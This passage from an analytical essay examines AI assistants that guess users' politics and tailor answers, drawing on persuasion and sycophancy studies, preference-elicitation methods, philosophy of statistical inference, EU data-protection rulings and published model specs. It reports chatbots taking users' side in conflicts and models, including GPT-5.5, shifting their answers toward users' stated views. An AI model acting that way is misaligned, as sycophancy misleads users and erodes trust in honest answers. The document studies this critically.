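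Hackenburg and colleagues also questioned people again a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. A single conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, although these conversations were designed to persuade.

### Voters who get someone else's message

Tailoring can also put off the people it was not meant for. For *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), Hersh and Schaffner asked 2,500 Americans in October 2010 to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for Williams, a fictional congressional candidate. They described him as a Democrat or a Republican who promised to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives.

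Support averaged around 50 when Williams appealed to the middle class and around 30 for most of the narrower appeals. Only about 7 percent of respondents belonged to a union, so even if the union appeal had not changed their support, everyone else's would have had to fall by more than 20 points to produce that average. Union members and Latinos did not clearly prefer the appeals meant for them. The exception was born-again Christians, who were more supportive when a Republican appealed to religious conservatives.

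In the published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Hersh and Schaffner concluded that voters who got the wrong appeal penalized candidates enough to cancel the gains from targeting. In the earlier formula, $g$ was small for most groups and $l$ was large, so a campaign would have needed very accurate guesses for narrow appeals to be worthwhile.

The comparison with an assistant is loose, because other voters can infer something from a promise to work for unions about what the candidate will do in office, while a badly tailored answer about a fuel tax has no such implication. The broad appeal was also an unusually good default, since about 86 percent of Americans place themselves somewhere in the middle class.

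The experiment does, however, suggest that a record of acceptances can miss users' displeasure. These voters showed theirs because researchers asked them for a rating in a survey, but a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can just close the window. Suppose everyone who objects in the invented loop leaves for good. After five answers, 84 percent of the remaining users support A, up from 60 percent at the start. The developer would see more satisfied users and a more accurate guess, but only because the assistant had driven away most of the people it misjudged.

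### What happens over weeks

Most of these experiments measured people's views once, within minutes of a conversation. A few researchers have followed people for longer or tested more personal subjects, but not with political tailoring. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. This makes it plausible that the effects of repeated agreement build up over time, though feeling that friendships take effort is quite different from holding an opinion on immigration.

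Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one experiment, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot didn't. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the comparison was with a chatbot built not to be sycophantic, so the result doesn't show how either group would have felt without a chatbot.

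None of these studies follows the whole process from a guess based on a proxy, through weeks of tailored answers, to a lasting change in the user's views. When researchers tailored answers to a person, they usually relied on the person's stated views. When they used a slant that could conflict with those views, they had chosen it in advance or at random. Each step in the process is plausible, and several have experimental support, but multiplying their effects to estimate the overall effect would be guesswork.

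An experiment could directly test whether tailoring makes the guess come true. A system would guess each new user's politics from a name or first message, then tailor its answers to that guess for a random half of users and give the rest a common default. Several weeks later, an independent survey would measure both groups' views. If the system had become more confident about the first group but the two groups' views still matched, only the system's record of those users would have changed, not their views. If users in the first group had moved toward the system's guesses, including the wrong ones, the guesses would have started to come true.

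The number of people needed may be one reason such a study is hard to do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

$$n=15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. If tailoring moved opinions by one point on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation were 30, each group would need about 14,000 people. Asking everyone's views at the start would help. If answers at the start and end had a correlation of 0.8, about 5,100 people per group would be enough. That is still a lot for a university team to follow for several weeks, but a tiny share of the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in February 2026.

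## Asking users, or showing them the guess

An assistant can check its guess about a user right away, either by asking the user before it answers or by showing them the guess and letting them correct it. But models are often bad at asking. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which leading models tried to learn users' preferences by asking questions. In 29 percent of attempts, the resulting answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

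Asking users is difficult partly because an answer can depend on dozens of preferences, while most users care about only a few of them and won't answer many questions. A question about a preference the user doesn't care about wastes their time.

### Choosing the first question

In an invented example, half of an assistant's users want detailed explanations. Of those, 80 percent also want worked examples, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Before the assistant asks anything, the chance that a new user wants examples is

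$$0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3=0.55$$

An assistant might estimate a 55 percent chance that a new user wants examples. If it asks whether the user wants detail, that estimate rises to 80 percent after a yes and falls to 30 percent after a no. Asking about detail therefore makes its best guess about examples right 75 percent of the time instead of 55 percent.

Suppose that half of users also want humor, regardless of their other preferences. The assistant is as unsure about humor as about detail, but asking about detail is more useful because the answer also helps it guess the third preference, while an answer about humor doesn't help it guess either of the others. If it asks about humor, it gets 2.05 of the three preferences right on average (1 for humor, 0.5 for detail and 0.55 for the third). If it asks about detail, it gets 2.25 right (1 for detail, 0.75 for the third and 0.5 for humor).

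CAPE, the method that Bose and colleagues propose, uses the same idea. One way it can compare questions is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no preference that a user has with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 50 percent and 0 when the answer is certain. A good question is one that should reduce the entropy of the whole profile a lot. In the example, asking about detail reduces the entropy of the preference for examples from 0.99 to an average of 0.80, while asking about humor leaves it at 0.99.

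CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. When a new user arrives, it starts with those patterns, asks the most informative question, updates its estimates after the reply, and picks the next question. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and a language model writes an answer that fits that profile.

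In one of the paper's examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who says yes about humor and the user who says no about formal definitions.

### How much the questions add

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems. Their simulated users cared about only two to four preferences each, and CAPE could ask about 15. On the paper's scale, an answer written with no information about preferences scores 0, and one written with the user's true profile scores 100. If the judge gave those two answers 40 and 90 points, an answer with 80 points would score 80 percent, because it closes 40 points of the 50-point gap.

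| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of the population | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

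The paper's main result is that CAPE scored 80.8 percent on alignment with users' true preferences, compared with 68.5 percent for reinforcement learning. (This doesn't mean that CAPE guessed 80.8 percent of preferences correctly.) But the third row matters more for the choice between asking users and giving them all a common default. Giving every user an answer written for the average profile scored 75.5 percent without asking anything, and five well-chosen questions added about five points.

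The savings in questions need the same caution. The model trained by reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to match its performance in mathematics, and 7 times as many in medicine. On the other two sets of problems, it still did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But on three of the four sets, this model did worse after five questions than a guess based on the population average, which requires no questions. It had settled into a fixed routine, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions in the same order.

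Most of CAPE's advantage over the population average came from knowing how preferences go together. When Bose and colleagues removed those patterns, asking more questions hardly helped. With the patterns kept, six random questions did as well as five chosen ones.

These patterns also cause the remaining errors. In the invented example, asking 100 users about detail reduces wrong guesses about examples from 45 to 25. Ten of those 25 users want detail without examples, and 15 want examples without detail. They answered honestly, but the assistant guessed wrong because their preferences differ from those of most people who gave the same reply. Bose and colleagues warn that patterns learned from a population can also carry social biases. They recommend telling users when an answer depends on an inferred preference and letting them correct it.

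### Learning from choices

Some people find it easier to choose between two answers than to describe what they want. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from such choices. For each request, the system writes two answers. The first follows its current estimate of the user's taste, while the second also favors wording whose appeal to the user is still uncertain. The user picks one, and the system updates a small reward model for that user without retraining the language model. To allow for some inconsistency in users' choices, the method assumes that the better an answer suits the user's taste compared with the other, the more likely the user is to pick it. It calculates this probability with the same formula that Jiang and colleagues used for clicks.

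In the experiments that varied the number of choices, scores rose steeply over the first 20 and peaked after 40 to 60. That is little data for machine learning, but it is a lot of choices to ask of someone with one question about a fuel tax. GPT-4o simulated the user, and the main tests covered four styles (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting). The method was fairly robust to mistaken choices. In one test, Qu and colleagues set out to reverse 30 percent of the choices, and the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. An untrained reward model scored 0.451.

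Unlike CAPE, T-POP doesn't start from other users' profiles. Where it hasn't yet learned a user's preferences from their choices, it relies on the underlying language model, which developers have usually trained on the preferences of many people. A user's choices would also be hard to interpret on a political question. Someone who picks the answer that opposes the fuel tax may find it clearer, or may just agree with it. Since raters tend to favor answers that match their beliefs, a system that learned from political choices could become sycophantic toward each user.

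### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant has to notice that it doesn't know a relevant preference before it can ask about it. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called ALOE-Unseen, made up of 3,820 conversations with fictional users. Each conversation reveals part of the user's profile and ends with a request that depends on another part. For example, a user who has never mentioned food might ask for a restaurant recommendation, and the assistant should recognize that it doesn't know their tastes or allergies.

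A small open model scored 34.7 percent on this test, as judged by GPT-4.1. After Zhang and colleagues trained it to keep a profile of the user and check whether the profile covered the request, it scored 68.4 percent. The training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller on other conversations. Because every request in the collection has something missing, the score doesn't measure how often the trained model asks unnecessary questions.

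The profile has more than 300 subcategories, including ethnicity, income, medical history and values. An assistant with such a profile to fill in will know almost nothing about a new user. If the user asks about abortion, the assistant can survey the arguments without knowing what the user believes. But it may treat the user's values as a gap to fill, as if they were a food allergy, which it would need to know about to avoid recommending a restaurant that could harm the user.

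### A language model's opening guess

CAPE needs profiles from earlier users, and a new service has none. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, had a language model supply the starting guess instead. They asked it about trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveler would pay to save an hour. If the model's estimate is 30 francs, saving 20 minutes is worth 10 francs, and the system predicts that the traveler will probably reject a train that is 20 minutes faster but costs 15 francs more. The system then revises its estimates as it observes the traveler's real choices.

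Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the system had seen any of a person's choices, it predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a baseline system with no information about preferences. The largest gains are somewhat inflated, because the baseline did worse than chance on the two sets of travel choices. On London journeys, accuracy rose from 21.6 to 61.9 percent, but random guessing would have been about 25 percent accurate.

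Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task, such as the fact that people dislike paying more. Adding information about the person improved accuracy on three of the seven sets and lowered it on the other four, though some of these differences may be due to chance. It helped most with the London journeys, where the information included whether the traveler had a driving license, which directly affects how they can travel. For credit cards, accuracy fell from 65.9 to 62.7 percent. The information there covered only the customer's age, gender and income, and age and gender are only proxies for what someone wants from a credit card.

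The guess also loses its value quickly. On three of the seven sets, the uninformed system caught up in accuracy after seeing a single choice. By a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, the language model's guess was worth about as much as a survey of 6 to 40 people. The model was also greatly overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each figure, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from people's choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad range.

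### Showing users the guess

A system can ask users about themselves before it answers, or it can guess, show them the guess and let them change it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) took the second approach with TalkTuner, a chatbot they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. It used probes to read a Llama 2 model's internal representation of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat showed the most likely value of each, with a confidence percentage, and users could set a value and get a new answer. Setting a value changed the model's activations, much like the steering described earlier.

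Nineteen people used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. All the participants had degrees and 11 were women, so guessing "adult woman with a college education" for everyone would have been right more often, 86 percent of the time, if the two participants over 35 were under 65. Across all messages, TalkTuner's guesses were more accurate for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

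The controls were more revealing than the guesses because they let people see how the chatbot would have answered somebody else. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Nearly half of the 19 participants noticed some kind of biased answer. In an ordinary chat window, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

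Participants strongly wanted to see the panel (an average rating of 6.11 out of 7), and ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses about them. But five found seeing the guesses uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy having to tell the chatbot that they are poor. The study had only 19 participants, 16 of them students or researchers, so these reactions may not be typical.

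A later study, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own chat histories, each with the messages that supported it, and asked for their reactions. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave note might suggest that the user feels under pressure at work. The researchers' own program made these inferences, so ChatGPT had not necessarily made them. Participants were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong or gave a distorted picture. Others were accurate, but the user wanted to keep them hidden or saw no reason for the system to know. A button for correcting mistakes helps only with the wrong or distorted inferences. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences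 than with the chatbot's own company using them.

TalkTuner's panel did not include politics. With a political setting, a user could discover that an assistant had written its answer on the fuel tax for a rural conservative, then switch to "liberal" to see what that answer had left out. But many users would probably choose their own side and leave the setting there, and a one-sided answer can still mislead someone who asked for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension between giving people the biases they want and serving society as a whole, but do not pursue it.

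The most useful political setting might be "unknown", which would tell the model to answer as if it had no information about the user's politics. It may also be the hardest to build, since Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer models toward having no information about the user and the attempt backfired.

### Asking about politics

Some services already ask people for their political views. Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice site, asks 75 questions, or 30 in its short version, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025). CAPE asks only five. Chatbots can also give voting advice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tells Google's Gemini where people stand on taxes, immigration and climate change and how important each issue is to them, then asks it to name one party for each person in the 2025 German election.

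People who use a service that recommends political parties want it to know their views, because the recommendation depends on them. But *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that whoever writes the questions determines which political disagreements count, and that small design choices can substantially change the recommendation. Some of these questionnaires, like CAPE, use a voter's earlier answers to choose the next question.

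Someone who asks an assistant whether the fuel tax should go up has not asked for this kind of service. If the assistant chose its questions as CAPE does, it would probably begin with the user's party or ideology, because that predicts more of their other views than an opinion on any single policy would. That is one of the most intrusive questions it could ask, and the answer would be a weak guide to the user's view of the tax, as it was in the invented district. Asking about the tax directly would settle it.

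Asking users about their politics avoids misclassifying them, but a truthful reply could make the next answer worse, because the assistant may accommodate the user's views. A user who says they are conservative gives the assistant the kind of label that shifted the answers of all six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit. If the assistant stores the reply, it may also shift later answers on other subjects.

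Style and politics differ in other ways that may keep these methods' success from carrying over. The population average may have done so well on style partly because a medium amount of detail is a reasonable compromise between users who want more and users who want less. An average position on abortion is a position of its own, and people on both sides may reject it. The simulated users also had fixed preferences and reported them when asked, while real people often have no settled view on something like covenant marriage and may invent one when asked. Bose and colleagues say that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't yet considered, which is what users want help with on many political questions.

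### Asking what kind of help someone wants

An assistant can instead ask what the user wants to do. For the fuel tax, it might offer to estimate what an increase would cost them, set out the main arguments, or help them prepare for a debate. The user's choice changes the answer a great deal without revealing how they vote. A cost estimate also clearly helps someone who wants one, while it is less clear that an opponent of the tax is better off with an answer written for opponents.

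In practice, asking what help a user wants can be close to asking about their politics. If an assistant asks "Would you like the case for the tax or the case against it?", many people would answer with their own side. The assistant could reduce this problem by adding "both" as an option, or by giving the strongest arguments for each side before it offers to expand on one. It should also avoid inferring the user's politics from the choice, because a user who asks for the best case against the tax may be an opponent, a supporter preparing for a debate or a student with an essay to write.

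Asking users what kind of help they want takes time, and a menu of options before every political answer would soon become irritating. For most first questions, the assistant could give a short overview straight away and ask its question at the end. Users who only wanted the overview can ignore the question, and those who wanted something more specific, such as the cost of driving to work, can say so briefly.

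## Moral objections, law and developers' rules

Some people would object to an assistant guessing what they think of a fuel tax, even if the guess were right and did them no harm, because guessing does not let them speak for themselves as asking would. The earlier comparison of tailoring with a common default left out this objection because it counted only what users gain and lose. The objection might apply to a guess that changes the answer. It might also apply to a silent guess, which the assistant makes but does not use in its answer.

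### Treating people as individuals

In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen describe Parker, a head of college admissions who throws out an application because he associates the applicant's name, Muhammad, with a racial group that has a higher crime rate. Most people would say that Parker fails to treat Muhammad as an individual, but philosophers disagree about what treating someone as an individual means.

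Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, answers that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the first uses all the relevant information reasonably available to them, whether or not it is statistical. Parker fails this test because he has Muhammad's CV in front of him and doesn't use it. An assistant that relies only on a user's rural postcode passes if no other relevant information is reasonably available to it.

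The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson thinks this definition misses what is distinctive about the complaint. A doctor who overlooks a blood test also ignores available information, but the patient would call that careless, not disrespectful. Eidelson (2013) argued in *Treating People as Individuals* that the requirement allows generalizing from groups, so long as one respects a particular quality that people have. Eidelson explains in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that this quality is autonomy. People can make their own choices, and over time those choices partly shape their lives and characters. Judging someone without regard to their choices is like judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials.

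Anyone judging a person should therefore give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how that person has chosen to live, and should leave room for them to choose differently in future. In Eidelson's example, an employer rejects an applicant because of his criminal record, despite obvious evidence that he has changed.

Eidelson applies this to guesses about politics. The US Supreme Court has called it "offensive and demeaning" to assume that people of the same race share a viewpoint. Eidelson replies that this could mean either that people conventionally take offense at the assumption or that it is disrespectful in itself. He sees nothing disrespectful in itself about a reasonable prediction that Black voters in a state will form a political bloc. He thinks it is disrespectful to let an inference from race replace what someone has shown about themselves.

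By this standard, the assistant in the invented district can infer from a rural postcode that a user probably supports Party A without being disrespectful, but it would be disrespectful if it kept treating them as a supporter after they argued against A's policies. Two of the models that Fu and colleagues tested came close to doing this when conservative users argued for the left-leaning side.

Eidelson's account also ranks cues by whether they reflect a person's decisions, so its ranking can differ from one based on accuracy. People choose to join a gun club or to call abortion "killing an unborn child", but not the name their parents give them. If a name and a club membership predicted someone's party equally well, a system that used only the name would ignore the person's decision to join the club.

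Both accounts depend on what information is reasonably available. Parker has a CV to read, and an assistant has a user who can reply within seconds. If the user's opinion will shape the answer, a system that guesses it from a postcode has failed to collect evidence it could easily have got. This is a better argument for asking than for improving the guess. It hardly applies to a silent guess, because a system that gives everyone the same answer doesn't need the user's opinion.

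Leaving room for future choices matters most when a tailored answer omits arguments. If an assistant leaves out the case for the fuel tax because the user probably opposes it, it treats their opinion as settled, when they may have asked in order to decide. (Eidelson treats an action's effect on people's ability to shape their lives as a separate issue, so this goes somewhat beyond his account.)

Munch and Knudsen object that autonomy is too broad to explain the complaint. Someone who wrongfully locks a person up disregards their autonomy, but not obviously their individuality. In their view, treating people as individuals means recognizing that their actions come from their own beliefs, desires and intentions. But it is a mistake to ignore the group when people act as part of one that has intentions of its own. If a party organizer asks for help with the local branch's response to the fuel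 tax, an assistant should treat the request as the branch's. Rural voters have no such joint intentions, so an assistant can infer little about what a person has decided from the fact that they are a rural voter.

### Whether any evidence is truly individual

Other critics doubt that anyone can judge a person without statistics. Liu and Liang (2020) give the example of someone who says "sweetie" to another person. A listener concludes that the two are a couple, but only because people who use the word usually are. The seemingly individual evidence is therefore a generalization about everyone who talks that way. Liu and Liang name Lippert-Rasmussen among the theorists who doubt that individual and statistical evidence differ fundamentally.

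The same is true of political statements. If a user says they support Party A and an assistant concludes that they oppose the fuel tax, it is relying on the fact that 65 percent of A's supporters oppose it. Even a user who says "I am pro-life" has not said what they think about a pregnancy that threatens the woman's life, so an assistant that assumes an answer is relying on other people's opinions.

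A developer therefore can't avoid statistics by using only what users say. But a guess can be statistically sound and still give someone grounds for complaint. *Differences That Make a Difference*, a chapter on profiling by computer, describes profiling as a universal feature of human cognition. It also gives the hypothetical example of an ambitious young woman whose employer expects less of her because other women leave work to raise children, though she has never considered doing so. She can find this unfair without disputing the employer's figures.

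The statistical reply is close to a complete defense of a silent guess. If the listener does nothing wrong by concluding that two people are a couple, it is hard to see what is wrong with estimating that someone with a rural postcode probably supports A. The reply is much weaker when the guess changes the answer, because a user who never saw the arguments for the tax has reason to complain however the system made its guess.

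### Beliefs that might wrong someone

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Rima Basu argues that a silent guess about a person can wrong them. Basu describes a waiter called Spencer who believes that a Black diner will tip less than a white one. Spencer cites studies that show such a difference on average, and he denies any ill will. Basu grants for the sake of argument that Spencer's belief fits the evidence, but still thinks that it wrongs the diner.

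Basu argues that Spencer's belief about the diner can be wrong even if he gives no worse service, though many people would disagree. In one of Basu's cases, a security guard named Jake believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He hates his employer, so he lets her go, as he would have if he had thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks he has still wronged her, because people care what others believe about them as well as how others treat them. Jada is wronged even if she never learns of his belief, much as most people think that someone whose partner secretly cheats on them has a grievance.

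Jake's belief is a close human parallel to a silent guess. If Basu is right about Jake, an assistant that infers a user's politics and then gives the common answer may still wrong the user. But Basu assumes from the start that Spencer wrongs the diner, and claims only to make room for the idea that beliefs can wrong people. She leaves open which beliefs do so. Her reasons draw heavily on the history of racism, so they apply much better to guessing someone's party from their race than to guessing it from their well water.

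It is also unclear whether a language model believes anything in the relevant sense. Probes show that a model's activations can contain information about a user's supposed race or gender, but Jada minds that another person thinks she is a thief. A note saying "probably conservative" in a profile that a company's staff can read is more like Jake's case than a guess that exists only in activations, which disappear once the answer is complete.

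A common objection to Basu is that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't have duties about them. She replies that philosophers dispute both claims, and that the principle is less obvious than the idea that Spencer did something wrong. The objection barely applies to a developer, which can decide whether to build a system that stores guesses about users' politics. Stopping a model from forming such guesses may be harder, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found.

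Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, took a milder view, arguing that how much evidence a belief needs to be justified can depend on the moral stakes. The earlier formula similarly required a guess to be more accurate if a mistake would do more harm, but it applied only to acting on the guess. Basu's standard would apply to the guess itself.

### The reply that beliefs wrong no one

In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), Enoch and Spectre accept that beliefs can hurt people but deny that a belief in itself can wrong anyone. They discuss a recovering drinker who stays sober at a party, where a colleague spills wine on the drinker's sleeve. At home, the drinker's partner smells the wine and concludes that the drinker has relapsed. It seems natural for the drinker to want an apology for the belief alone.

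They ask what would happen if the partner did not fully believe it. Suppose the partner had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the drinker had started again, and the smell of wine raised this to 80 percent. The drinker would feel much the same, so a theory that condemns the belief should condemn the rise in probability too. But the smell is evidence, and the theory would then require the partner to ignore it.

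This is a serious difficulty for applying Basu's view to assistants, because a classifier produces probabilities. In the invented district, a rural postcode raises the chance that a user supports A from 60 to 69 percent. If a guess wrongs the user only when it is sufficiently confident, it is hard to say at what percentage the wrong begins. If any increase in probability wrongs the user, then taking account of the postcode wrongs everyone with a rural one.

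Basu could accept that morality sometimes forbids believing what the evidence supports. Enoch and Spectre reply that a conscientious person would then have to think something like "The evidence shows that my friend behaved badly, but for moral reasons I refuse to believe it", which is barely coherent. They also argue that the view could undermine itself, because it might imply that people should not believe it if believing it had bad political effects.

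The argument about coherence has less force against a rule for software, because such a rule doesn't require anyone to believe something they think is false. A developer can decide that a program should not calculate the probability that a user is conservative, or should not use that probability, much as a court can keep evidence from a jury.

Enoch and Spectre still have to explain why such beliefs seem wrong. They argue that this is partly because inferring something about a person from facts about their group is often bad reasoning. In one of their examples, almost all the guests at a party are white and almost all the catering staff are not. A white guest mistakes a non-white guest for staff and asks them for a drink. The figures support guessing that a non-white person picked at random is staff, but this guest was not picked at random. Applying the figures to this guest requires a reason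 to think that they are typical, and knowing of nothing unusual about them is not enough.

The same problem affects the 69 percent in the invented district. That figure describes all rural voters, while the user is a rural voter who has asked a chatbot about politics. Suppose that 10 percent of A's 180 rural supporters ever do this, and 30 percent of the other 80 rural voters. That makes 18 supporters of A and 24 others, so only 43 percent of the rural users who ask about politics support A. The assistant's best guess would then be that the user doesn't support A.

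The rest of the explanation concerns actions and attitudes close to the belief. The partner may owe the drinker a chance to explain before reaching a conclusion. The white guest perhaps should have looked for more evidence, and may not have done so because of a racist attitude. Enoch and Spectre think these failures can wrong people and are easily mistaken for a wrong in the belief itself. For an assistant, the duty to hear the person out would usually mean asking users about their views and accepting their answers.

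Many people also wish that a particular person found them attractive, and may be deeply hurt to learn that the person doesn't, but that person doesn't wrong them by not being attracted to them. Similarly, a user could wish that an assistant had not guessed their politics without being wronged by the guess. Monteiro and colleagues found that people sometimes minded accurate inferences about themselves. This supports Basu's claim that people care about such inferences, but Enoch and Spectre could accept that claim without agreeing that the inferences wrong anyone.

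Everyone in this debate can object to a tailored answer that hides half of an argument, because giving it is an action. They disagree about guesses that don't change the answer. For developers, the practical question is whether it is enough that their assistant ignores such a guess, or whether they should also prevent it from making and keeping one. A man in Austria took a version of this question to court.

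### The Austrian Post case

In 2017, the postal company Österreichische Post began collecting information on the political affinities of Austria's population. It used an algorithm to group addresses by social and demographic criteria, and sold the results to organizations for targeted advertising. The company inferred by statistical extrapolation that one man had a high affinity with a particular Austrian party. He had not consented to this, and the attribution offended him.

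The company had not passed his supposed affinity to anyone else, but he said that its keeping the information had upset him greatly, damaged his confidence and made him feel exposed. He asked the Austrian courts to stop the processing and award him €1,000. They ordered the company to stop but refused the money, partly because Austrian law compensated this kind of harm only if it was serious enough. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

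On May 4, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-300/21 that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must also have suffered damage, and the breach must have caused it. But the damage need not be financial, and national courts may not require it to reach a threshold of seriousness. National law determines how to calculate the amount, as long as the person receives full compensation for the damage. The Court left the Austrian courts to decide whether this man's feelings counted as damage.

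No outsider ever learned of the guess, just as none learned of the security guard's belief about Jada, but the man still got an order against the company. This doesn't show that Basu is right, because the company had calculated and stored the affinity, and the GDPR governs those actions whether or not beliefs can wrong people. On compensation, the judgment is closer to Enoch and Spectre, who separate harm from wrong. To be compensated, a person whose politics a company guessed unlawfully must also prove that the guess harmed them, though even slight distress may be enough.

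### Sensitive data that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to personal data "revealing" political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin and some other matters. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Article 9 has no general exception for a company's legitimate interests, which can sometimes justify processing less sensitive data.

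The word "revealing" could cover an opinion that someone has only inferred, and the Court of Justice read it broadly in case C-184/20 (August 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their private interests and an ethics commission to publish the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The declarations did not mention anyone's sexual orientation, but the Court held that the information was sensitive because a reader could deduce a person's orientation from the partner's name.

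A later judgment against Meta, C-252/21 of July 2023, added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court treated customers' orders for medicines as health data even though a customer might be buying for somebody else. A company would therefore struggle to defend a political label by arguing that it is only probable or that it turned out to be wrong.

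None of these cases concerned a chatbot. A note in an assistant's memory that a user is probably conservative looks much like the affinity Österreichische Post stored. It is less clear whether the article covers a guess that exists only in a model's activations while it writes one answer. Such a guess would also be hard to prove, since it leaves no record that a user could ask to see.

Article 9 mainly governs which data a company may use and does little to regulate the quality of its inferences. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law protects people much less against companies' inferences about them than against misuse of the data they provide. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation. Before drawing one, a company would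 have to justify its choice of data, explain why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and show that its method is accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

The GDPR doesn't name such a right, but the proposal is a useful test of a guess about the fuel tax. An assistant that combined two independent cues to guess the user's party, and then used the party to guess their view of the tax, would be right 58 percent of the time, which is poor evidence that the guess is reliable. Explaining why the user's view is relevant would be even harder, because someone who asks whether the tax should go up needs the arguments, and those are the same whatever the user already thinks.

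Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer their political opinions, race, religion, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, such as an image of their face. The words of a message are not biometric data, so although a company may not use a program that guesses a person's politics from a photograph, this ban doesn't stop it from using one that guesses from a question about abortion.

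The distinction is less clear for voice assistants. A system that analyzed the sound of a user's voice to guess their politics could fall under the ban, while one that made the same guess from a transcript would not. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines make a similar distinction for emotions, treating typing rhythm as biometric but not the typed text. Text is exempt from the ban because the law's definition of biometric data doesn't cover it, although text may well be better evidence of someone's politics. Article 9 can still apply to it.

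### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers can set stricter rules for themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution. Neither has a specific rule for an assistant that has inferred a user's politics, but some of their general rules are relevant.

Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. If users state their own position with a question, the assistant may acknowledge it but should not change its stance just to agree with them. Under the section on fairness, it should not make assumptions based on a user's background or identity. These rules seem to rule out both guessing a user's views from a postcode and changing an answer to match the user's stated opinion.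 GPT-5.5's answers on abortion, which moved toward whichever side the scripted user had taken, are hard to reconcile with the rule against changing stance to agree with the user.

The two rules still leave a gap. If an assistant infers that a user is conservative from what they said about guns last month, it has not relied on their background, and the user has not given a position on the fuel tax. A developer could close the gap by adding that an assistant should not use a person's known or inferred politics to decide which arguments to include.

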